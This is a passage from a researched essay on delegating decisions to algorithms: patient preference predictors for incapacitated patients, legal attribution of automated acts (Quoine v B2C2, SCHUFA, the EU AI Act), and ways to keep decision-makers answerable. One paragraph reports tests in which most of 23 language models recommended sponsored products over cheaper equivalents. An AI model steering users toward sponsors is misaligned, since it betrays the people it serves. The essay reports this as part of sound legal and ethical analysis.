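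Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients what they would want in an imagined situation and having the surrogates guess their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, with a 95% interval of 63% to 72%, as *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports. They did better on scenarios involving the patient's current health (79%) than on those involving dementia (58%). A single informal conversation about the patient's wishes didn't help. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), gives a median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

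Earp and colleagues call surrogates, who are 68% accurate, only slightly better than chance. Even so, comparing them with a coin toss can overstate how well they know patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. Surrogates were 96% accurate about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always said yes would have been 97.5% accurate. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

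### Predicting what a patient would want

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about which treatments they would want in various situations and record their age, gender, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose.

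Critics object that this relies on other people's values. Even if most women like S would refuse artificial feeding, S might want it. The available data may also reflect influences other than preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor trained on those orders could treat a patient's distrust of hospitals as a wish to receive every possible treatment.

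Earp and colleagues' personalised version, called the P4, would instead learn from the individual. Developers would take an existing language model and train it further, or fine-tune it, on the patient's emails, social media posts and medical records. They could also use the patient's answers to treatment questions or to a series of trade-offs, much like the head's comparisons. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide, and how sure they would be.

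Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tested systems similar to the P4 in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third used more detail about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, similar to the 68% for surrogates in the older studies. The more evenly the participants were divided, the more impressive this accuracy is, as the stroke example shows.

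A much smaller study got a higher figure. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train a language-model agent to act for them in five resuscitation scenarios, and the agent agreed with them 86.7% of the time. This figure covers at most 75 decisions, and one scenario involved a treatable illness for which doctors would resuscitate by default. The participants had also just told the agent their preferences, whereas a P4 trained on old emails would have to infer them. Examples alone may not be enough for a language model. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions, although simple models fitted to the same choices did much better.

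Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. They take the figure from Park and colleagues' simulations of survey answers, which matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own. The simulations' raw accuracy was only about 73%, even with extra survey data, so the advantage over surrogates looks much smaller, though survey questions and treatment decisions aren't directly comparable.

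Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, so all of these tests use hypothetical choices. Those choices may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients unexpectedly changed their end-of-life preferences.

Earp and colleagues also accept a criticism that makes the P4 harder to test. They now say it should identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose differently. For example, doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. But that patient might say no if asked in a test whether they would accept the drug, and a predictor that correctly chose the drug would then score worse.

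### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) face a dilemma. If a patient's emails and posts contain evidence relevant to the decision, people should read it directly. If they contain none, the predictor relies on patterns in its general training data, and therefore on other people's preferences, which personalisation was supposed to avoid.

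Marchegiani illustrates this with the case of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice recently told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than paralysis, brain damage and life on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its output would leave out when she made that remark and to whom. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 might still produce an equally confident prediction.

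The case is hardest when the evidence conflicts. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that condemned withdrawing life support in cases like hers. She recently confided her doubts to a friend but still tells her family what they expect to hear. The older view appears far more often in her messages, so a fine-tuned model would probably repeat it. Earp and colleagues propose giving important sources more weight during training, but Marchegiani replies that private messages to family and to a friend would get the same weight.

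As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a search system that quotes relevant statements with their dates, contexts and sources. It would list evidence on both sides and leave the decision to the family and clinicians. This would expose more of Alice's private life, including other people's messages, but the family could see the evidence for any conclusion.

A system that quotes evidence still has to interpret it. In Marchegiani's sample output, the search system lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might not want life-sustaining treatment. Many people would donate their organs after death and still want doctors to do everything possible to save them. With the search system, Alice's sister could notice the doubtful inference and reject it, which she couldn't do if it were hidden in a P4's parameters.

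The dilemma also seems to leave out a third possibility, that a prediction could use the patient's own values without repeating something they had said. The head never mentioned a 20% threshold, but the twenty answers together imply one. A patient's answers to a series of treatment trade-offs could similarly support a prediction about a new situation, even if no single answer settled it. The dilemma is therefore much stronger against a P4 trained on emails and social media than against one trained on answers to well-designed questions.

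Earp and colleagues published their 2026 defence a month before Marchegiani's article, so it doesn't answer the dilemma directly. It does give an example of a useful output, in which a P4's prediction comes with an explanation that cites an email from 1990. A man had written that he would never want to be kept alive in the state of a friend's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke. This example rather supports Marchegiani's argument, because the email is the only persuasive part of the output.

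### Preferences and acts of will

Signing an advance directive is making a decision, as signing a contract is, and even a perfectly accurate prediction of someone's preferences would not be a decision by that person. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call an advance directive "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who complains about a hospital in an email hasn't decided anything by doing so. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar warning from the ethics committee of the Italian intensive-care society, that digital traces don't automatically count as expressed wishes.

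Earp and colleagues agree that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than satisfying their preferences, but reply that better options are often missing. Despite decades of campaigns, many people never write a directive, and a directive may not cover what eventually happens. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning, in which people discuss future treatment with professionals, makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler concede that planning's record is mixed, but conclude that it needs better digital support.

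One proposal that largely avoids this dispute is to have a P4 draft a directive while the person still has capacity, so that the person can correct and approve it. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion, which came from two of their commentators. The person's review and approval would turn a prediction into a decision, much as the head's reading and approval turn inferred weights into a policy. The proposal would do little for a person who approved the draft without reading it, and it can't help someone who has already lost capacity.

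### The surrogate's burden

In an interview with Stacey Kusterbeck for Relias Media, Wendler said that surrogates who stop treatment can feel responsible for the patient's death, while those who continue it may feel bad about putting the patient through it. Supporters of predictors hope these tools will relieve this distress, but whether they should depends on what the surrogate finds hard about the decision.

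S's husband may suffer because he doesn't know what she would want. Good evidence about her wishes would help with that, and he could still decide. He may also suffer because he has to decide, and a predictor could relieve him of that only if he let it settle the matter. The doctors might then follow the husband, and the developer might say the system was only advisory, in which case nobody would have weighed whether S should live.

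Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler saw three possible roles for a predictor. It could be a discussion aid, a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that stands unless there is compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. With a discussion aid, S's husband has to reach a decision and can explain it. With a weak default, he could decide by not objecting. A strong default moves much of the discretion to whoever adopted the policy, so the hospital should have to explain why it gives his word less weight than a prediction.

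If S had trained the predictor herself and asked others to follow it, a faithful prediction would be attributable to her. But she couldn't explain the prediction, notice a mistake in it or veto it. Her clinicians would have to answer for how they used it, and the developer for how the system had been tested and what it produced when it had little evidence. If the developer presented a guess with as much confidence as a quotation from S, and her family believed it, the developer would bear much of the blame.

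Patients seem fairly open to preference predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want one used if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% would not. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one liked the idea, but a recurring view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

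That attitude may be common. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A more accurate prediction won't change the decision of someone who isn't trying to follow it. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose also using predictors to improve decisions about a patient's best interests.

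Some patients may also care more about who decides than about getting the treatment they would have chosen. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred to have a surrogate decide for them, though the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval: 17% to 90%). Overruling the family with a prediction, even an accurate one, would go against such a patient's wishes.

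Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on AI-based predictors and found more arguments against them than for them. The count is not very informative, because half of the publications were commentaries, and people often write commentaries to disagree. Supporters count lower healthcare costs as a benefit, but the surrogates in the interviews feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. A hospital that pays for the treatment should therefore not decide alone how much weight to give a prediction.

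### What each side would accept

Few of these writers reject every use of a model. They disagree about how much a model may do and what conditions must be met first.

| Position | What the model may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Susienka | Make some high-stakes decisions | The affected person wants it, or the alternatives are worse; the public has debated which decisions to protect |
| Barocas and colleagues | Replace some official judgements | The decision rule has good reasons behind it, and people can understand and contest it |
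| Funer and Hempeler | Estimate a patient's wishes | The patient left no explicit guidance; predictors don't displace efforts to help people record their wishes |
| Marchegiani | Find and quote the patient's own statements | The family and clinicians can see the sources and decide what they mean |
| Earp and colleagues | Predict the patient's preferences as one piece of evidence | Researchers have tested it; the patient or surrogate consents to each type of data; surrogates and clinicians remain responsible |
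| Surrogates in the interviews | Inform the surrogate | The surrogate decides how to use it |

For incapacitated patients, the positions in the table keep a person involved who can disagree with the model. Marchegiani's condition seems the most useful addition, because a husband who sees only the prediction "she would refuse treatment" has little basis for disagreeing. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to report how uncertain it is. That would help, but he couldn't learn from a confidence figure whether the prediction comes from a conversation last month or a joke from ten years ago.

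These conditions are hardest to meet for a patient who has neither a directive nor a surrogate. Six of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Earp and colleagues think that even a predictor no better than a typical surrogate could be a major improvement for such patients, whose care might otherwise reflect none of their own preferences. Funer and Hempeler cite a proposal to give the algorithm the authority to decide. Most of the roles Sim and colleagues imagine give it less authority, including one as a proxy whose decisions need human sign-off. The person who signs would probably be a clinician who never knew the patient and so could not check the prediction against memories of them. The clinician could still read the statements behind the prediction, ask whether the treatment would serve the patient's interests, and refuse to sign if the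 statements and the interests supported different decisions and nobody could explain why.

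## Who answers in law

When a clinician signs off on a prediction, a court can question the clinician. Many automated systems act before anyone has looked at the result, and courts and legislators have had to work out who is legally responsible for them. The rules discussed here cover trading software, credit scores and medical devices. None mentions preference models, so applying them to the head of screening takes some inference.

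### Whose act is it?

A contract requires two parties to agree, but computers can place and accept an order while both parties are asleep. Such an order can still form a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in the legal database Trellis, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A buyer therefore can't escape a purchase just because no person saw it happen.

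The United Nations' trade law commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide the following year (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree in advance to whom an automated action will be attributed. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Unless another law provides otherwise, a party also can't excuse a breach of the law merely because it used an automated system.

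It isn't always obvious who "uses" a system, since a company may rent software that somebody else runs. Under the guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing at the time. UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools, and avoided the word "decision" in one article because it might imply that the systems have a will of their own.

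A party does not always bear the loss from an act that the law treats as its own. Suppose a hospital's purchasing system orders 500 scanners instead of 5. The order is the hospital's, but the hospital may still be able to cancel it under the ordinary law of mistake. UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional article for such cases. Under this article, the seller could not rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the hospital did not expect it.

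Businesses can avoid some of these disputes by writing their own rules into contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

Another approach would treat the system like a human agent, such as a broker. In US law, a person becomes an agent by agreeing to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. That other person, the principal, then bears the consequences of anything done within the agent's authority, including mistakes. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this law fits AI agents badly. They use "AI agents" to mean systems, typically language models connected to other software, that pursue a goal for a user and choose the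 steps themselves.

Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user who gives the instructions. The user can't see or change most of what the others have done. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can provide any of these. On loyalty, they cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On disclosure, they argue that an AI agent has no reliable access to its own reasoning and so can't report it honestly. Finally, the threat of a lawsuit deters misconduct by human agents because they have money and a reputation to lose, which an AI agent doesn't.

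An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, considers making the provider the legal agent instead. It imagines a literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches a new author's book to hundreds of publishers. LitAI would be the author's agent and take full responsibility for what its software did. The author could then sue LitAI, but providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can claim.

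*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) focuses on developers. Lee calls them "shadow principals" because they keep extensive influence over an AI agent that supposedly acts for its user, and the user can't see that influence. Lee thinks current agency law lacks the tools to deal with them, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

A preference model can favour whoever chose the questions it learned from, even though it looks more loyal than most AI agents because it learned from the person it serves. Suppose the vendor of one of the shortlisted diagnostic models also supplied the elicitation software, and left out any question about delays because its own product is slow. The weights could match every answer the head gave and still favour the vendor, and the head would have no reason to suspect it. Agency law still applies as usual between people. If the hospital had hired the analyst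 to act for it, and the analyst knew about the omission but didn't disclose it, the analyst might well have breached a duty to the hospital.

### Whose state of mind counts?

Many legal rules depend on what a person knew, but a person may know nothing about what their software is doing. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about this to the Model Law but left the question to judges. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

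Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 traded there using software that its director, Boonen, had designed. When the exchange had too few orders for the software to calculate a sensible price, it offered to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. On 19 April 2017, Quoine's own trading program malfunctioned because Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to its systems, and the exchange almost ran out of orders. Quoine's platform then closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

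Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake, which can release someone from a contract if the other side knew they were making a serious mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Quoine argued that if the traders had met face to face just before the deal, B2C2 would have realised something was wrong. Four of the five judges rejected this imagined meeting as artificial, since both sides had chosen to let computers trade for them.

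The majority instead worked backwards from the output to what Boonen knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so what it did depended on how Boonen had programmed it. He didn't need to have foreseen this particular breakdown. He would have had the relevant knowledge if he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and had meant to take advantage of the mistake. The majority also counted anything he learned after writing the software and before the trades. Otherwise, a programmer could discover a flaw, leave the software running to profit from it, and plead that he hadn't known about it when he wrote the code.

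The trial judge found that Boonen chose the price partly so that the software would always have a figure to work with, and partly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered traders who used borrowed money. On those findings, B2C2 had not known of any mistake, and the majority held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades, which was enough to defeat part of Quoine's case.

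The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He argued that judges normally begin with the circumstances in which a deal was made, and that the majority's question leaves those circumstances out. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 had already given its answer in an email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and said that using them doesn't mean accepting whatever they do when they obviously malfunction. A court could still refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin.

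The majority's approach is harder to apply when a model has learned a person's preferences. The trial judge looked to the programmer as the person "responsible for causing it to work in the way it did", which describes Boonen well because he chose the price himself. With a learned model, the analyst writes the algorithm and the decision-maker's answers produce the weights, so both cause it to work as it does. The analyst may understand the search without knowing why the decision-maker dislikes delays, while the decision-maker may know those reasons but not the threshold that follows from them. A court that examined each of them separately might find that neither had the relevant knowledge.

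Suppose the programme trains a preference model on the head's past purchases and lets it buy software licences automatically. The head had twice bought a licence that a vendor had obviously underpriced by mistake. The model learns to favour very cheap offers and buys a €90,000 licence that a vendor has listed for €900. The analyst never meant to exploit anyone's mistake. The head might have, but only if they knew that those purchases would train the model, and the die-roll studies found that choosing examples leaves much more room for denial than writing a rule does. Mance's approach avoids having to establish what either of them intended, because anyone who saw the €900 price would recognise the mistake, whether a person had written the buying rule or an algorithm had learned it.

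What the head learned later would also help the vendor, because the majority took later knowledge into account. If the head reviewed the purchases, noticed the pattern and left the model running to profit from it, the head's original ignorance would no longer matter. Avoiding the information might not protect the head either, because Singapore's courts treat shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. Failing to open the analyst's report probably falls short of that, but it could still count as constructive knowledge, which covers what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. In Singapore, the other side's constructive knowledge lets a party escape a contract only if the other side also behaved unconscionably.

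The ruling concerns deterministic software, and courts outside Singapore don't have to follow it. A model with two fixed weights is deterministic, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. UNCITRAL's guide records one suggestion, that a person's state of mind might show in a system's design and in the circumstances in which someone puts it into operation. Because the suggestion includes those circumstances, the state of mind of a decision-maker who chose to install the model could count even if they wrote none of its code.

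### When is a model's output itself the decision?

The patient sent home by the screening programme has a different complaint from a trader who wants to cancel a deal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm every output.

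SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice limited that defence in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. On SCHUFA's view, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court of Justice did not say how often a lender would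 have to depart from the score before it was no longer drawing strongly on the score.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on what such a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she was not creditworthy. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

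Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company can't refuse outright on that ground. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The teachers in Houston, whose scores came from secret software, had no such procedure to use before they sued.

### What must the deploying organisation do?

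These rulings give people something to ask for after a decision has affected them. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties that apply before anyone complains. They fall on the "deployer", the organisation or person using an AI system under its authority. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as it does for recruitment and credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

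Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that they use them according to the instructions. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. A hospital would be unlikely to meet the oversight requirement by assigning a radiologist who sees only the system's output, "clear", and has no power to question it.

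As of December 2026, none of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start for listed uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. It did not change the text of Article 26.

| High-risk system | When the deployer's duties start |
|---|---|
| A use that the Act lists, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
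| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| Already in use, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later start date. The delay came mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

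Some weaker rules already apply. Deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 regulation softened an earlier duty to ensure it. The regulation also allows deployers to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so a hospital could use patients' ethnicity to check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently.

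### Applying the four questions to the head of screening

Suppose that the screening programme is a public body in an EU country.

The law is clearest about whose act a decision is, because an algorithm isn't a legal person. If a preference model bought the diagnostic software automatically, UNCITRAL's rule would treat the purchase as the programme's, whether or not the weights matched the head's preferences, because the rule attributes even unexpected results to the user. The model's fidelity therefore matters much less here than in the moral argument about whose values the choice expressed.

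UNCITRAL's rule covers only contracts, so we can only infer that a court would reason the same way about the patient's care. The head acted on the programme's behalf, so the patient would probably have a claim against the programme, whether or not they also had one against the head personally. The rulings above don't settle whether anyone owes compensation, which depends on national rules about negligence and defective products.

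No ruling discussed here settles whose state of mind counts when a decision is made by a learned model of someone's preferences. *Quoine* suggests that a court would consider what the analyst and the head understood when they set up the model, and what they learned while it was running. If the analyst had told the head that the weights were swapped, and the head had kept using the model, the head could not use their initial ignorance as a defence. A court applying negligence law would probably reach the same result more directly, by asking whether the head had taken reasonable care.

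The GDPR's rule on automated decisions probably doesn't cover the preference model's choice of a diagnostic model, because that choice applies to everyone and is not a decision about an identified patient. If the programme automatically sends a patient home whenever the estimated risk is below 20%, that is a decision about a particular patient and rests solely on automated processing, and missing a follow-up for cancer very likely counts as a significant effect. Because the decision uses health data, the programme would also need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

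If a radiologist signs the results but confirms almost all of them, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the output is still the decision. This is an inference, because in SCHUFA one company produced the score and another used it, whereas here a single programme may do both.

If the rule applies, the patient is entitled to an explanation of how the programme used their data. The threshold for follow-up is probably among the "principles actually applied", so the programme would have to disclose it. The programme could tell a patient with a 15% risk that 20% would have led to a follow-up, and which changes in their data would have raised the estimate that far. But the Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerns how a company reached a result, not whether its policy was right, so the patient might still not learn why the head would accept only four false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

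If the diagnostic model is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it will be a high-risk system, and the programme will take on the deployer's duties from 2 August 2028. It must find a competent overseer and can't leave the head to cope alone. If the programme installs the model before that date, it will have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly first. This assumes that the programme counts as a public authority and that legislators don't move the dates again.

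The preference model is harder to classify. It ranks products and doesn't diagnose anyone, so it probably isn't a medical device. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, but choosing software doesn't seem to count. The diagnostic model could therefore be high-risk while the preference model that selected it is not. Someone assigned to oversee the diagnostic model might then satisfy the Act without asking where the 20% threshold came from.

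## Ways of keeping the person answerable

The AI Act may never require anyone to ask where the 20% threshold came from, so a programme that wants the head of screening to answer for the threshold has to make its own arrangements. Bhateja and colleagues, who added prices and delays to metric elicitation, suggest some in an ethics statement. They describe four risks and propose a remedy for each, but have not tested any of them.

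| Risk | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm learns one person's preferences, which may not suit others | A doctor wants a fast model in order to treat more patients, but a patient would prefer an accurate one | A compulsory workshop about the other people affected |
| Someone leaks the learned trade-off | The press reports how a hospital weighs missed cancers against costs | Strict security, and encryption that stops even authorised users from reading the exact weights |
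| Users are unsure what they want | A practitioner's answers don't match the priorities they meant to apply | A survey before the elicitation that makes them think about their values |
| A user hides behind the algorithm | Someone chooses a cheap, fast and less accurate model, then blames the black box | A clause that obliges users to explain the algorithm to everyone affected |

The clause directly addresses agency laundering, because a head who has to tell patients that the algorithm learned the head's own preferences can't also use the algorithm to avoid responsibility.

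But the clause conflicts with the encryption. A patient who hears that the weights express the head's preferences will want to know what those preferences are and why they are right. The head can't defend weights that nobody may read, and the hospital's board can't question them. Encryption would also hide swapped weights, or a lower weight on older patients, from the only people who could correct them. It might not even keep the weights secret, because in the simplest kind of elicitation, the weight on healthy patients equals the risk threshold, so anyone who knows which risks lead to a follow-up can work out the weights.

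It makes sense to keep patients' data confidential, and perhaps a clinician's individual answers, but not the weights that the hospital applies to everyone. Publishing a trade-off could cause a scandal, as Bhateja and colleagues point out. But if the trade-off is defensible, the hospital can prepare its defence, and if it isn't, patients have a good reason to find out.

The workshop and the survey seem too weak as described. The workshop would tell users that somebody else bears the burdens they avoid, but in Klockmann and colleagues' dictator games, telling people that their choices would affect future players made no significant difference. A programme could instead give the same comparisons to a group of patients and ask the head to explain any large difference between the patients' weights and the head's own.

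The survey asks how important speed, accuracy and money are, but it does not directly affect the algorithm. It would be more useful if the analyst compared the survey answers with the learned weights. If the head writes that a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms and the algorithm infers a ratio of four to one, the head should find out why before the programme installs anything.

### Rules that a committee can defend

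A less drastic way to protect confidential judgements is to reveal only as much as a justification needs. *Accountable Approval Sorting* (Belahcene, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2018) considers a committee that sorts candidates into good and bad. The procedure and the decisions are public, but the votes are secret. Each member ranks the candidates and approves everyone above some point in the ranking. A candidate is good if the members who approve form a sufficient group. Adding a member to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient.

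The "members" can also be criteria. A hospital could sort diagnostic models by cancers caught, false alarms and price, and require every sufficient group of criteria to include cancers caught. That would express the rule that a model must catch at least 90% of cancers, which a weighted sum can't represent.

Suppose an auditor wants to check that the decisions are consistent with such a procedure. Belahcene and colleagues proved that they are if and only if, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected candidate, at least one member approves the accepted candidate but not the rejected one. The committee therefore has to reveal only enough approvals to show this for every pair. In an example with six candidates and five members, the views of three members are enough, but in the worst case the committee has to reveal something about every member.

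This proof shows that the procedure could have produced the decisions, but not that the committee followed it. In the same example, two quite different sets of approvals lead to identical decisions. A committee could decide by favouritism and look for suitable approvals afterwards. Failing the test is more informative, because it means that no approvals could explain the decisions.

A rejected candidate wants to know why the committee had to reject them. The committee explains this by showing that accepting the candidate would contradict its reference cases, which are past decisions it treats as settled. For example, if the hospital rejected a diagnostic model last year, it can reject a new one that is no better on any criterion. That argument is simple, but others need several comparisons at once, and a vendor might struggle to follow them.

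For some candidates, the reference cases allow either decision. The committee can then adopt a default in the candidate's favour or against it, or decide freely and disclose more about its reasoning. This may be the method's most useful feature for accountability, because it identifies the decisions that precedent can't justify and that somebody has to justify with a new reason. But the method can only establish consistency with earlier decisions. If the earlier decisions undervalued older patients, new ones can be fully consistent with them and just as unfair.

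*A Model for Accountable Ordinal Sorting* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, defines accountability as a decision-maker's ability to "own" what a system recommends. The head could own a recommendation that follows from their earlier decisions, as long as they still stand by those decisions. *Accountable classifications without frontiers* presents a model with this property that supports every recommendation with an argument, but also reports some flaws in the model.

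### Readable copies of an unreadable network

A programme that already uses a neural network can fit readable rules to it. Fossemò and colleagues did this with networks trained on people's preferences among recipes, and reported results for the ten people whose networks were most accurate. Sets of up to five rules, fitted to all of a person's choices, agreed with the network on 65% to 74% of recipe pairs. Two stricter scores, precision and recall, stayed below 50%.

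Rules that had to explain only one choice, and others very similar to it, mostly agreed with the network 80% to 98% of the time. The highest figures come from pairs so alike that the network usually gave the same answer to all of them, which made agreement easier. As the pairs became more alike, the rules' agreement with how people had rated the ingredients and cooking methods fell from about 64% to 58%. The method produced no rule in 5% to 10% of cases, which the averages leave out.

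Rules that copy the network well may still copy the person poorly. Suppose a network matches 80% of the head's answers, and the rules match 70% of the network's. If each question has two possible answers, the rules could match anywhere from 50% to 90% of the head's answers, depending on how often they differ from the network on questions it got wrong. An analyst should therefore also test the rules against the head's own answers.

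Fitting rules directly to people's answers may be better than using a network. When Fossemò and colleagues did this, their best version correctly predicted 77.5% of the answers held back for testing, although it took about 43 hours of computing. A programme should at least try this before settling for an unreadable network.

### Explanations and misplaced blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations a system generates after a decision can make it harder to hold the right people responsible. People blame others for acting on bad reasons, so a system that offers reasons may start to look blameworthy, and its developers may escape notice.

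An explanation can also give the people affected a false sense of control. A rejected borrower who learns that they lacked collateral may be unable to do anything about it, yet the refusal now looks partly like their own fault. Developers could deliberately encourage either impression.

The screening programme could do this by accident. Suppose it tells a patient that mentioning their mother's cancer would have raised their estimated risk above 20%. That could be true, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling encourages this kind of explanation. But the patient may feel responsible for the missed tumour, even though the programme never asked about relatives.

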